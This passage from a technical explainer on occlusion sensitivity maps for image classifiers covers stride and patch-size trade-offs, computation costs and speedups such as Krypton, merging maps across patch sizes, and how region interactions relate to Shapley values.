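If the stride is larger than the patch, parts of the image go untested. On a 224-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch at stride 32 has seven positions per row, which cover 112 of the 224 columns. The patches also cover only half of the rows, so they cover a quarter of the image. The heatmap can still look complete because upsampling fills in the gaps.

Upsampling adds apparent detail even where there are no gaps between patches. On a 224 × 224 image, MATLAB's default patch and stride produce 9 × 9 = 81 measurements. By default, MATLAB then uses bicubic interpolation to expand these into a smooth map of 50,176 pixels. The measurement grid may determine where a rounded peak appears in that map.

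With a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 16, patches start at pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on. Only the patches starting at 80 and 96 hide pixels 96 through 108, and both hide all 13. If the classifier relies on just one of these pixels, the map is the same whichever one it is, and smooth interpolation puts the peak at pixel 102.

A second map with the grid moved by half a stride, here 8 pixels right and 8 down, tests for this. The patches starting at 72 and 88 hide pixel 96, while those starting at 88 and 104 hide pixel 108, so the two cases produce different maps. Combining both grids puts the peak at 98 in the first case and 106 in the second, each 2 pixels from the true position instead of 6.

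With a 29-pixel patch, the original grid has 169 positions and the shifted grid has 144, so the check less than doubles the number of passes. If the two maps disagree, both can be reused in a stride-8 map. Two more grids, one shifted only to the right and one only down, complete that map, and the four grids together take the same 625 passes as running stride 8 from the start.

Small movements of a peak are normal when the grid shifts. But if an 8-pixel shift shrinks a drop of 0.5 to 0.1, the result depends on exactly where the patch lands, and the region needs a finer stride before interpretation. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel tokens, an 8-pixel shift would also misalign every patch that had lined up with the tokens. Shifting the grid by one token avoids this, for example by 16 pixels for a 32-pixel patch at stride 32.

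### From stride to seconds

The number of forward passes is the square of the number of positions per side, so halving the stride requires about four times as much computation. The running time falls as the stride grows, although Samek and colleagues write that it "increases quadratically with the step size".

Their timings give a throughput that can be used in estimates. With a patch of 32 pixels and a stride of 16, a map takes 169 passes. On a GPU, they made 4.0 maps per second for ResNet-50, or about 676 passes per second. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network that needs more computation, they made 2.4 maps per second, or about 406 passes per second. Older hardware is much slower. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, measured 3.3 seconds for a batch of 160 images with VGG-16 on a Tesla K80 GPU, or about 48 passes per second.

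The table applies the fastest and slowest of these rates to a 224-pixel image and a 29-pixel patch.

| Stride | Grid | Forward passes | Overlap of neighbouring patches | Time at 676 passes per second | Time at 48 passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 × 196 | 38,416 | 97% | 57 s | 13 min |
| 3 | 66 × 66 | 4,356 | 90% | 6.4 s | 90 s |
| 8 | 25 × 25 | 625 | 72% | 0.9 s | 13 s |
| 16 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 45% | 0.25 s | 3.5 s |

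For a single image, even stride 1 is practical on the faster hardware. For 1,000 images at the same rate, stride 3 takes 1.8 hours and stride 16 takes about 4 minutes. Each additional patch size requires its own set of passes.

These rates assume that the program runs images through the network in batches. The result for each patch position is independent of the others, so a program can process as many positions at once as memory allows, or spread them over several machines. MATLAB has a setting for the batch size. Captum runs one position at a time unless the user raises its limit, which leaves a modern GPU mostly idle. The gain is not always large, however. Nakandala and colleagues found that batching alone less than doubled the speed of computing their maps.

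Timing a few batches on the user's own machine and multiplying by the number of batches needed gives the safest estimate. Published warnings can be far off. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* reports that covering one pixel after another takes up to several hours per image. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, which would take 74 seconds at 676 passes per second and 17 minutes at 48. A run would take three hours only at fewer than five passes per second.

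Averaging over several fills is a more common reason for very long run times. Prediction difference analysis, for example, averages over 10 samples at each position. Zhou and Kainz put this at 501,760 passes per image, or 172 minutes for VGG-16 on their GPU, plus about 5 minutes to draw the samples. They replaced the 10 samples with their expected value, so that each position needs only one pass. This made the method about 10 times faster.

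Replacing the average of the outputs with the output for the average input is exact for linear layers. It is approximate for other layers and works best where the samples differ little. Zhou and Kainz tested it in AlexNet on 200 images, comparing it with an average over 500 samples at one fixed position. The error was close to zero for more than half of the images. Even with this replacement, a map for VGG-16 would take about 17 minutes.

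### Larger inputs, attention and 3D scans

A larger photograph requires no extra computation if the program shrinks it to the network's usual input size. If the network instead receives more pixels, both the number of patch positions and the computation per pass can increase.

The work in a convolutional layer is roughly

(C_in × k²) × (C_out × H × W)

multiplications, where C_in and C_out are the numbers of feature maps going in and coming out, k is the filter width, and H and W are the height and width of the output. Doubling the input's width and height doubles H and W in every layer, so each pass costs about four times as much. The number of positions depends on what the user does with the patch and the stride.

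| Input | Patch size | Stride | Forward passes | Cost per pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 29 | 3 | 4,356 | 1 | 1 |
| 448 | 29 | 3 | 19,600 | 4 | 18 |
| 448 | 29 | 6 | 4,900 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 448 | 58 | 6 | 4,356 | 4 | 4 |

With both settings fixed, the map takes 18 times as much computation. Scaling both with the image keeps the number of passes at 4,356, but the patch then hides as much of the scene as before, so the map cannot isolate anything smaller. The third row is often the better choice, because it halves the patch relative to the scene and takes only 12% more computation than the last row.

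Doubling the width and height of a vision transformer's input gives four times as many tokens. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold, while the rest of the work only quadruples. In a common size of vision transformer (16-pixel tokens, 768 numbers per token), attention accounts for about 4% of the multiplications at 224 pixels, 15% at 448 and 41% at 896. A pass at 448 pixels takes about 4.5 times as much computation as one at 224, and a map with a fixed patch and stride takes about 20 times as much. Networks such as the Swin Transformer compute attention only inside small windows, so their computation grows with input size more like that of convolutional networks.

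In a three-dimensional scan, the patch moves in three directions, so halving the stride in each one multiplies the number of passes by about eight. In *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025) made occlusion maps of brain scans from 407 patients who had had a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. The scans measured 128 × 128 × 28 voxels. The patch measured 18 × 18 × 4 and moved in steps of 10, 10 and 3, which gives 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296 positions. Both the patch and the stride were smaller in the direction with only 28 slices.

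Five networks made each prediction, and Herzog and colleagues averaged their maps, so one patient took 6,480 passes. A stride of 1 in every direction would have taken about 1.5 million. They also made Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted similar regions, looked smoother and needed less computing, and they recommend Grad-CAM for this reason.

### Recomputing only what the patch changes

A 16×16-pixel patch alters about 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image, yet an ordinary program repeats the classifier's entire computation at each position. In 2019, Nakandala and colleagues built Krypton, a tool that avoids most of this repetition. It treats computing the map as a database problem, in which a small change to the data should not require redoing every query.

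1. Krypton runs the original image through the network once and stores the output of every layer.
2. For each patch position, it calculates which part of each layer's output the patch can affect.
3. In each layer, it takes that part and a small margin from the stored values, pastes in the changed values, and applies the layer to this piece alone.
4. Before a fully connected layer, which needs the complete input, it pastes the changed piece into the stored output and continues as usual.
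5. It processes many patch positions together, all drawing on the same stored copy.

The affected part grows from layer to layer. If a region w values wide has changed, a layer with filters k wide that move t values at a time changes at most

⌈(w + k − 1)/t⌉

values across, where the brackets mean rounding up. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with filters 3 wide, and halves the width of its feature maps after each block. Applying the formula to a 16-pixel patch in the middle of the image gives these sizes at the end of each block:

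| Block | Width of the feature maps | Width of the changed part | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

By the end of the network Krypton has nothing left to reuse, but the early layers account for much of the computation. Over all 13 layers, it does about 15% of the usual multiplications, so the speedup for this patch is at most about 6.8 times.

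Nakandala and colleagues measured speedups of 5.4 times on a CPU and 3.9 times on a GPU over complete forward passes run in batches, using a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4. The exact version of their method produces the same map as the ordinary method. The approximate version adds two shortcuts, and its speedup depends on the images. They used retinal scans, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs.

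| Network | Exact, CPU | Exact, GPU | Approximate, CPU | Approximate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8–34.5 | 8.6–16.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9–14.8 | 3.1–6.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7–8.0 | 2.3–4.5 |

The paper's largest speedups, 5 times for exact maps and 35 times for approximate ones, come from VGG-16 on a CPU, and the 35-times speedup was only on retinal scans. For Inception-v3 on a GPU, the exact version was slower than the ordinary method. The change from the occluding patch spreads faster in ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 than in VGG-16, and Inception-v3 also has many branches that Krypton has to cut and rejoin. GPUs gain less because they spend time copying pieces of stored data. An early version that copied the pieces one after another was slower than recomputing everything, so Nakandala and colleagues wrote custom GPU code to copy them in parallel.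 The GPU still finished sooner than the CPU, despite its smaller speedup.

Krypton stores every layer but still cut peak GPU memory by up to 58%, because it keeps one full copy of the layers and only small pieces for each patch position. An ordinary batch of 128 images needs full-size layers for all 128.

*Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference* (Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues, 2020) extended the tool from three networks to any convolutional network. It also applied the tool to time series and to video from fixed cameras, where an animal walking through the scene takes the place of the occluding patch.

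### Krypton's two shortcuts

Projective field thresholding stops the changed part of a layer from growing beyond a set fraction of the layer's width. Krypton recalculates the middle of the changed part and keeps the old values at its edges. With a limit of 0.5, the changed part in the last block of VGG-16 stays 7 values wide instead of 14, which is a quarter of the area.

This works because a pixel usually affects the middle of its region much more than the edges. Many more paths through the network lead from the pixel to the middle than to the edges. A trained network can still have large weights on the few paths to the edges, so the error has no fixed bound.

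To choose the limit, Krypton makes exact and approximate maps for 30 sample images and measures how SSIM falls as the limit tightens. The user then chooses an acceptable SSIM. For a target of 0.9, the limits were 0.5 for VGG-16, 0.7 for ResNet-18 and 0.9 for Inception-v3. The actual SSIM exceeded the target in 80% of cases and never fell more than 0.1 below it. But SSIM averages over the whole map, so a high value does not guarantee that the approximate map preserves a small marked region.

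Adaptive drill-down makes a quick map at a large stride S₁, selects the fraction r of the image with the largest drops, and repeats only that part at a small stride S₂. The number of passes falls by a factor of about

S₁² / (S₂² + r S₁²).

With a coarse stride of 16, a fine stride of 3, and a quarter of the image selected, the speedup is 256/(9 + 64) ≈ 3.5, so a map that would take 4,356 passes takes about 1,250. The speedup can't exceed 1/r, which is 4 in this case, no matter how small S₂ is.

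Drill-down changes only which positions are occluded, so it also works for a vision transformer or a web service. If a service takes 0.2 seconds per image and accepts one image at a time, 4,356 passes take 14.5 minutes and 1,250 take about 4 minutes.

If the coarse map misses a feature because no patch hides all of it, the second stage won't refine that area. Selecting regions by the largest drops also leaves those that raise the score when hidden at the coarse stride, so a user interested in them should select by the absolute size of the change. The finished map has fine detail in some places and coarse cells in others, and a reader who doesn't know this may mistake the difference for a property of the image.

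### Why attention prevents exact reuse

Krypton's exact method relies on the patch affecting only its neighbourhood in the early layers. This doesn't hold in a vision transformer with global attention, because every token attends to every other token in the first layer. If a 16-pixel patch changes one token out of 196, all 196 outputs of that layer differ from the stored ones, and the program has to recalculate everything that follows.

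In a 12-layer transformer, about 2% of the computation can still be reused. Before attention, the first layer converts each token separately into the vectors it will compare, so the results for the 195 unchanged tokens stay valid. Restricting attention to small windows would allow more reuse, until later layers spread the change across the image. Some convolutional networks have a similar problem because, partway through, they rescale each feature map using its average over the whole image.

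Vision transformers allow other ways to reduce computation. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* deletes one token at a time and records how the prediction changes. This takes 196 passes for a standard input, and there is no stride to choose because the token grid sets the positions. Deleting more tokens at once also slightly reduces the computation per pass, since the network processes a shorter sequence.

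ViT-Shapley, a method from 2022, does most of its computing during training. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) describes it as training a separate network to estimate the importance of each token. Once trained, such a network does not have to test every position of a new image. It estimates a Shapley value, the average effect of adding a token to many different combinations of the others, whereas an occlusion map records the effect of removing one region from an otherwise complete image. The two can differ considerably when several regions contain the same evidence.

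### Estimating every drop from one gradient

Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, avoided the repeated passes altogether. Their patches follow moving objects through a video, which makes each pass expensive. They assumed that covering a small region changes the input only a little, so that the score changes almost in a straight line. For a still image, the drop is then approximately

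Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ),

where the sum runs over the values under the patch, gᵢ is the gradient of the score for value i, xᵢ is the original value and zᵢ is the fill. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. One forward and one backward pass supply all the gradients, and each patch position then needs only a sum. Stride 1 costs hardly more than stride 16.

The assumption is weak, though. A patch changes few pixels, but it can change each of them by a lot, for example from white to black. The approximation needs the changes in value to be small, and a small area does not ensure that. Suppose covering a region lowers the log-odds by 5, and that the log-odds themselves respond in a straight line:

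| Original probability | Actual drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.20 |

The estimate misses nearly all of the drop for the confident prediction and exceeds the largest possible drop for the uncertain one. Tracking the log-odds would remove the error in this example, but the layers inside a real network also make the response nonlinear. The shortcut also needs gradients, so it loses one of occlusion's main advantages.

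Uchiyama and colleagues had to modify the plain approximation in two ways to get good maps. First, they filled the patch with values expected from its surroundings. This requires no extra passes because the formula is linear, so averaging its results over many fillings gives the same value as applying it once to the average filling. Second, they kept only the terms that lower the score, so that positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. With this second change, the result no longer estimates the drop in score and cannot show regions that count against the class.

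The maps were evaluated by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important, and its score is lower when the class probability falls quickly. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and its score is higher when the probability rises quickly. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Videos and network | Actual occlusion | Taylor shortcut |
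|---|---|---|
| UCF101, R3D | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| UCF101, R(2+1)D | 0.507 | 0.460 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 0.282 | 0.234 |
| Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | 0.312 | 0.267 |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Kinetics-400, TimeSformer | 0.069 | 0.072 |

The shortcut did worse with the first two networks and slightly better with SlowFast and TimeSformer. It also placed the map's peak on the person in the video more often (76% against 68% for R3D). Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that gradients emphasise edges, which may suit SlowFast, TimeSformer and the boxes drawn around people. A better score on such tests doesn't mean that the shortcut reproduces the occlusion map. Running real passes at perhaps 50 positions and comparing the drops would check this directly.

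The measured speedup was modest. With 196 patch positions, a map took 0.30 seconds instead of 0.73, and with 784 positions it took 1.03 seconds instead of 2.55. Most of the remaining time probably goes into building the moving patches and their fills, since Grad-CAM, which also needs one forward and one backward pass, took only 0.02 seconds on the same network. The shortcut should give a much larger speedup with a fixed square and a plain fill on a still image.

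### Speed compared with other methods

Samek and colleagues compared the running time of occlusion with that of two methods that use the network's internals. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a nearly blank image to the real one, and in this test it evaluated 25 gradients per map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the values that contributed to it. One LRP map takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

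| Method | Maps per second, VGG-16 | Maps per second, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, patch 32, stride 16 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |

The comparison favors occlusion because the stride is large. With a 29-pixel patch at stride 3, an occlusion map would take about 11 seconds for VGG-16 and 6 seconds for ResNet-50, and LRP would be more than 1,000 times faster.

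In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers. Occlusion took 11.0 seconds per image on average, LIME 1.5, RISE 0.67, Integrated Gradients 0.48 and Grad-CAM 0.027. Occlusion and RISE both run forward passes on altered images, so occlusion probably took about sixteen times as long because it made more passes. Small differences between these timings mean little, since SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, took 21 milliseconds, less than the 32 milliseconds for a single plain gradient.

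Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the methods requiring more computation bring little practical gain, and recommend Grad-CAM as the default for most networks. They tested whether each map's highest pixel fell inside a box around the object, which a random pixel does 61% of the time. On a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 93% and occlusion 76%. On two sizes of EfficientViT, a transformer whose attention takes less computation, Grad-CAM scored only 70% and 55%, while occlusion scored 96% and 88%. Nishankar and colleagues advise against Grad-CAM for such networks, where occlusion takes seconds longer but gives a more reliable peak.

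## Combining several patch sizes

For some images no single patch size works, because the evidence for a class comes in several sizes. Suppose a classifier recognises a taxi by its roof sign, 10 pixels wide, and by its yellow side, 90 pixels wide and 90 high. A 10-pixel patch can cover the sign but hides only about 1% of the yellow area. A 90-pixel patch can cover either, but the map then shows the sign as an area up to 99 pixels wide. Some researchers make a complete map at each of several patch sizes and merge the maps. Others start with large patches and subdivide only those that cause a large drop.

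### A worked case: which images look authentic

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) merged maps made with three patch sizes. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They trained a small network on top of each of six pretrained convolutional networks, whose weights stayed fixed, to predict the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeating this ten times per network gave 60 models. The target score is therefore a predicted rating, not a class probability.

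For every pixel, they centred a square of zeros on it, ran the model and recorded the drop in the predicted rating. They did this with squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels and averaged the three drops:

S(x, y) = (Δ₃ + Δ₁₇ + Δ₆₅) / 3.

The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, so one map took 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 forward passes. Re Depaolini and Hasson give the running time for all 60 models as around two hours per image in one place and several hours in another. Two hours per image is two minutes per model, or about 1,250 passes per second. Because of the long running time, they mapped every test image with only one model per network and used all 60 models for just a few images.

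Most of these passes add little information. At stride 1, neighbouring positions of the 65-pixel square share more than 98% of their pixels. Strides of 3, 4 and 16 pixels for the three sizes would take 8,957 passes, about a seventeenth as many. Because the ten versions of each network differ only in their last layers, a program could also run the shared layers once per covered image and reuse the result for all ten versions.

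The procedure comes from Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features*. They used patches of six sizes (3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 pixels) and added up the drops in score, which ranks regions in the same order as averaging them. The score was how strongly their network matched a photograph with recordings of electrical brain activity from people looking at it. A second version measured drops in the log-probability of the correct class in Inception-v3. The classifier's maps correlated at 0.17 with where the viewers had looked, and the brain-based maps at 0.36. Both versions used the same six sizes, so this comparison does not test whether combining sizes helps.

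### What the merged maps showed

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, occlusion maps of the same image from different networks had an average correlation near zero, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, where it was 0.35. For some images, however, correlations across networks were above 0.5. Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately among the other four networks, and LIME maps agreed little.

The networks' predictions differed much less, with correlations with the human ratings ranging from 0.50 to 0.63. But the two VGG networks had mostly learned to recognise technical image quality, which correlates with perceived authenticity. When image quality was held constant, their predictions hardly correlated with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while the other networks still reached 0.15 to 0.24.

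Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a model can predict human judgments well without revealing which cues people use. If several models predict about equally well but their heatmaps mark different regions, nobody can tell from the predictions which heatmap, if any, marks the cues people use. They regard such heatmaps as weak evidence about how people think.

The near-zero correlation is harder to interpret. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that the maps' fine pixel-level detail may have lowered it. But the 65-pixel square produces a smooth map, which would dominate the average if that square also caused the largest drops. The networks may also have reacted differently to the zeros. For Grad-CAM, retrained versions of the same network agreed closely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. The merged occlusion maps have no such baseline because making them for all the versions would have taken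 too long. The study also gives no score for any of the three sizes alone, so it doesn't show whether merging helped.

Re Depaolini and Hasson rescaled each map to run from −1 to 1, with red for regions that raise the predicted rating and blue for those that lower it. These colours can mislead if the rescaling sets the lowest value to −1 and the highest to 1, because a drop of zero may no longer map to zero. For example, if the drops range from −1 to 5 rating points, a drop of zero becomes −0.67, so a region with no effect looks blue.

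### How the merging rule changes the ranking

Larger patches usually cause larger drops, so the result depends on how the program combines the sizes. The following invented numbers give the drop in the probability of "taxi" with the patch centred on each of three regions.

| Region | 10-pixel patch | 30-pixel patch | 90-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sign | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Grille | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
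| Yellow side | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Four common rules put the regions in four different orders:

| Rule | Roof sign | Grille | Yellow side | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Grille, side, sign |
| Maximum drop | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 | Side, grille, sign |
| Mean drop per 100 covered pixels | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.004 | Sign, grille, side |
| Mean after dividing each size by its largest drop | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Grille, sign, side |

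In the example, the 90-pixel patch dominates the mean because it supplies 61% of all the drops. Dividing each drop by the patch's area overcorrects, because enlarging a patch that already hides the whole roof sign removes hardly any more evidence but still shrinks the result. In the authenticity study, the largest square has 469 times the area of the smallest, so after division a drop of 0.002 from the 3-pixel square would outrank a drop of 0.9 from the 65-pixel one.

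Dividing each map by its own maximum gives every patch size the same weight, even if one map is nearly blank. If the largest drop at one size is 0.004, the division turns it into 1, and meaningless fluctuations count as much as a real drop of 0.5 at another size.

The mean locates small features better than the maximum does. Suppose a classifier depends on a single pixel, and covering it lowers the score by 0.3 whatever the patch size. With squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels, the mean is 0.3 in the 3-pixel square around that pixel, 0.2 in the rest of the 17-pixel square and 0.1 in the rest of the 65-pixel square, so it peaks in the right place. The maximum is 0.3 throughout the 65-pixel square, so the two smaller sizes add nothing.

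The mean and the maximum also differ when covering a location raises the score at one patch size and lowers it at another. The mean can cancel the two changes, while the maximum shows only the drop. Keeping the separate maps avoids both problems and needs no extra forward passes.

### Regions that follow the image

*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) replaces the square patch with regions that follow the image's colours and edges. The method divides the image into 2 regions, then separately into 4, 8, 16 and 32. It covers each region in turn, counts any rise in the score as zero and averages the five resulting maps. This takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 forward passes. The method fills each covered region with random colour close to the most common colour along the image's border, assuming that the border mostly shows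 background.

In a photograph of two dogs, covering the Samoyed lowered the probability of its class from 71% to 0.01%, while covering the other dog or the grass had little effect. A square patch could not have covered one dog as precisely.

Seo and colleagues report about 5 seconds per image with GoogLeNet, against 70 minutes for the prediction difference analysis of Zintgraf and colleagues. The 70 minutes were for a different network, VGG, so the 840-fold speedup is only a rough guide. Most of the gain comes from running fewer passes, since prediction difference analysis needed 655,360 of them for the 256 by 256 pixel image in that comparison. At 48 passes per second, the slow rate in the earlier estimates, the 62 passes in Seo and colleagues' method take 1.3 seconds, so dividing the image and preparing the fill probably took most of the 5 seconds.

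Their pictures show why they used several scales. A coarse division captured the overall shape of a large violin, while the smaller Samoyed needed at least 8 regions. They scored the merged map against other methods, but not against the single-scale maps. On 100 images, each showing one object on a white background, the merged map matched the objects' outlines best. That test suits the method unusually well, because the regions follow the outline and the fill matches the background almost perfectly.

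Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also divide the image into fragments at several scales, in a method they call a perturbation pyramid. A weakness of such methods is that they divide the image by colours and edges that the classifier may not use. If a region joins a white dog to the snow behind it, no map at that scale can separate the two.

### Dividing only the regions that matter

Making a complete map at every size wastes passes on areas that have no effect at any size. The adaptive drill-down in Krypton saves passes by using a finer stride in the important areas. Other methods make the patch itself smaller there. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, describe one called Ms-IV, short for Multiscale Interpretable Visualization:

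1. Run the network on a set of images of the same class and rank them by the logit for that class.
2. Divide the image of interest into four equal squares.
3. Cover one square with zeros, run the network again and find the image's new place in the ranking. The square's importance is the number of places the image has moved.
4. Do the same for the other three squares. Keep each square whose importance is at least a chosen fraction, such as 75%, of the highest.
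5. Divide each remaining square into four and repeat, down to a minimum size.
6. Rescale the values at each size to run from 0 to 1, add them up and use the total to brighten the important parts of the image.

On a 224-pixel image, the squares measure 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels. After the initial ranking, the procedure takes 20 forward passes if it keeps one square at each size and 1,364 if it keeps them all. Only the 112-pixel squares would line up with the 16-pixel tokens of a vision transformer, but Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. The full form of Ms-IV also switches off all feature maps except a chosen group to show where that group responds, which requires access to the network's internals.

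Importance is measured by the change in an image's rank, so a larger change in score can count for less. In an illustration from the paper, an occlusion shifts the scores of an image of a disc by 0.12, but the image stays first among the discs, so the importance is zero. Another shifts the scores of an image of a square by only 0.07, but the image falls from third to fifth, so the importance is 2. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues want this behaviour because it relates each image to the rest of its class. It also makes the map depend on the other images. An image far ahead of the rest can lose much of its score without losing its place, and if no occlusion changes the rank, the procedure stops with a blank map. The measure also ignores the direction of the move, so a region that counts against the class looks as bright as one that supports it.

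Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues compared Ms-IV with ordinary occlusion only by eye, on a few pictures, and used a 7-pixel patch for the ordinary maps. A patch that small often leaves most of the evidence visible, so 7 pixels was hardly a well-chosen size. In their numerical tests, they compared Ms-IV with LIME and Integrated Gradients. They covered the regions each method marked in 512 images, and covering the Ms-IV region changed the network's output more than covering the LIME region in about 70% of cases.

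### Evidence lost at the first cut

Any method that discards regions early can lose evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose a classifier can recognise a car by either headlight. Each headlight is 10 pixels wide, and the image's vertical midline runs through the 30-pixel gap between them, so the first cut puts them in different squares. Covering either square lowers the probability by only 0.01, because the other headlight stays visible. If a third square contains a number plate and causes a drop of 0.10, the threshold at 75% is 0.075, and the program discards both headlights. The later, smaller squares all lie around the number plate. A sliding 53-pixel patch would have found the headlights by covering both at once.

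Overlapping regions reduce this problem. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) starts with 49 patches of 56 pixels on a 224-pixel image, each overlapping its neighbours by half. One patch can cover both headlights if they are at the right height. The program fills each patch with its own average colour, adds any drop in the classifier's score to the map, and then tests smaller patches only where the map is at least halfway between its lowest and highest values. A single patch still cannot cover features that are further apart than the largest patch size. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses features whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

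Cooper and colleagues' maps took about 0.95 seconds each, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE, which averages over thousands of random masks. The map's highest point fell on the right object slightly less often than with RISE (54.6% versus 55.6% on one dataset and 85.6% versus 88.9% on another), and the deletion scores were also slightly worse. They argue that the best patch size can't be known in advance and that finding it may take many trials. They did not run those trials, so they have no comparison with ordinary occlusion at any patch size.

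Discarding regions also exaggerates the contrast between regions. Suppose large patches lower the score by 0.30 over one region and 0.14 over another, and the program tests smaller patches only on the first. If those add 0.25, the map shows 0.55 against 0.14, a ratio of almost 4. Smaller patches over the second region might have added 0.13, which would have made the ratio about 2. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of sizes tested there gives a fairer map.

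### Merged maps against one well-chosen size

In *Fast multi-resolution occlusion*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Rostami (2021) report that their method was 24.8 times faster than ordinary occlusion, 11.9 times faster than RISE and 2.3 times faster than LIME, averaged over five convolutional networks. They also report that its localisation was more accurate than that of the methods they compared it with. They followed this paper in the same year with *Enhancing Performance of Occlusion-Based Explanation Methods by a Hierarchical Search Method*.

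The factor of 24.8 depends heavily on the settings of the ordinary map. With a 29-pixel patch, raising the stride from 3 to 16 makes an ordinary map 26 times faster without any new method. Accuracy comparisons also depend on the settings, since a multi-size method can easily beat a single patch size that suits the images badly.

A convincing test would choose the best single patch size on one set of images, then compare that size with the merged map on another set, using the same number of forward passes for each. It should report results separately for small and large objects, because an average could hide a gain for one and a loss for the other. Until someone runs this test on a similar classifier and similar images, the separate maps are safer evidence than the merged one. If a program stores the patch size that caused the largest drop at each pixel, readers can also see whether a bright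 area comes from a small feature or only from the largest patch.

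## Reading drops, rises and blank areas

Each value on an occlusion map holds only for one patch, in one place and with one fill, while everything else in the image stays visible. A drop of 0.30 over a dog's left ear means that the classifier's score for "dog" is 0.30 lower when that square is covered, not that the ear accounts for 0.30 of the probability. If a second patch already hid the right ear, covering the left one might lower the score by 0.60, or not at all.

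Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this limit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Occlusion measures what a patch contributes to the full image and ignores every other combination of visible and hidden regions. Two separate regions have four combinations, but an ordinary map never tests hiding both.

### Two faces, and a wheel and a window

Suppose a classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with two faces. Covering either face leaves the probability at 0.9, but covering both lowers it to 0.1. A patch that covers one face at a time causes no drop at either, so the map is blank over both faces, even though together they account for 0.8 of the probability.

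Suppose a classifier recognises a bus only if it detects both a wheel and a window. The score is 0.9 with both visible and 0.1 if either or both are hidden. Hiding each part separately gives two drops of 0.8, which add up to 1.6, but hiding both together lowers the score by only 0.8. Adding up the drops in a marked region therefore doesn't give the region's share of the score.

Covering both parts at once separates the two cases. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the drops for each part and Δ_AB is the drop for both together, the excess is

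Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B.

It is 0.8 for the faces, which can replace each other, and −0.8 for the wheel and window, which are both needed. It is 0 if the parts contribute separately.

Log-odds are the better scale for this test because probabilities can make independent regions look redundant. Suppose the log-odds are 4 and two regions each contribute 3 independently. Covering one region lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, and covering both lowers it to 0.12. The drop from covering both exceeds the sum of the two single drops by 0.36 in probability but by 0 in log-odds.

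### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values, which date from a 1953 paper on game theory, divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For an image, the regions are the players and the score is the payoff. Imagine starting with every region covered and uncovering them one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score at the moment it appears:

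φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of regions and v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S appear before i.

Two regions have only two possible orders, so the average is easy to compute.

| Region | Rise if uncovered first | Rise if uncovered last | Shapley value | Drop on the occlusion map |
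|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each face | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wheel or window | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

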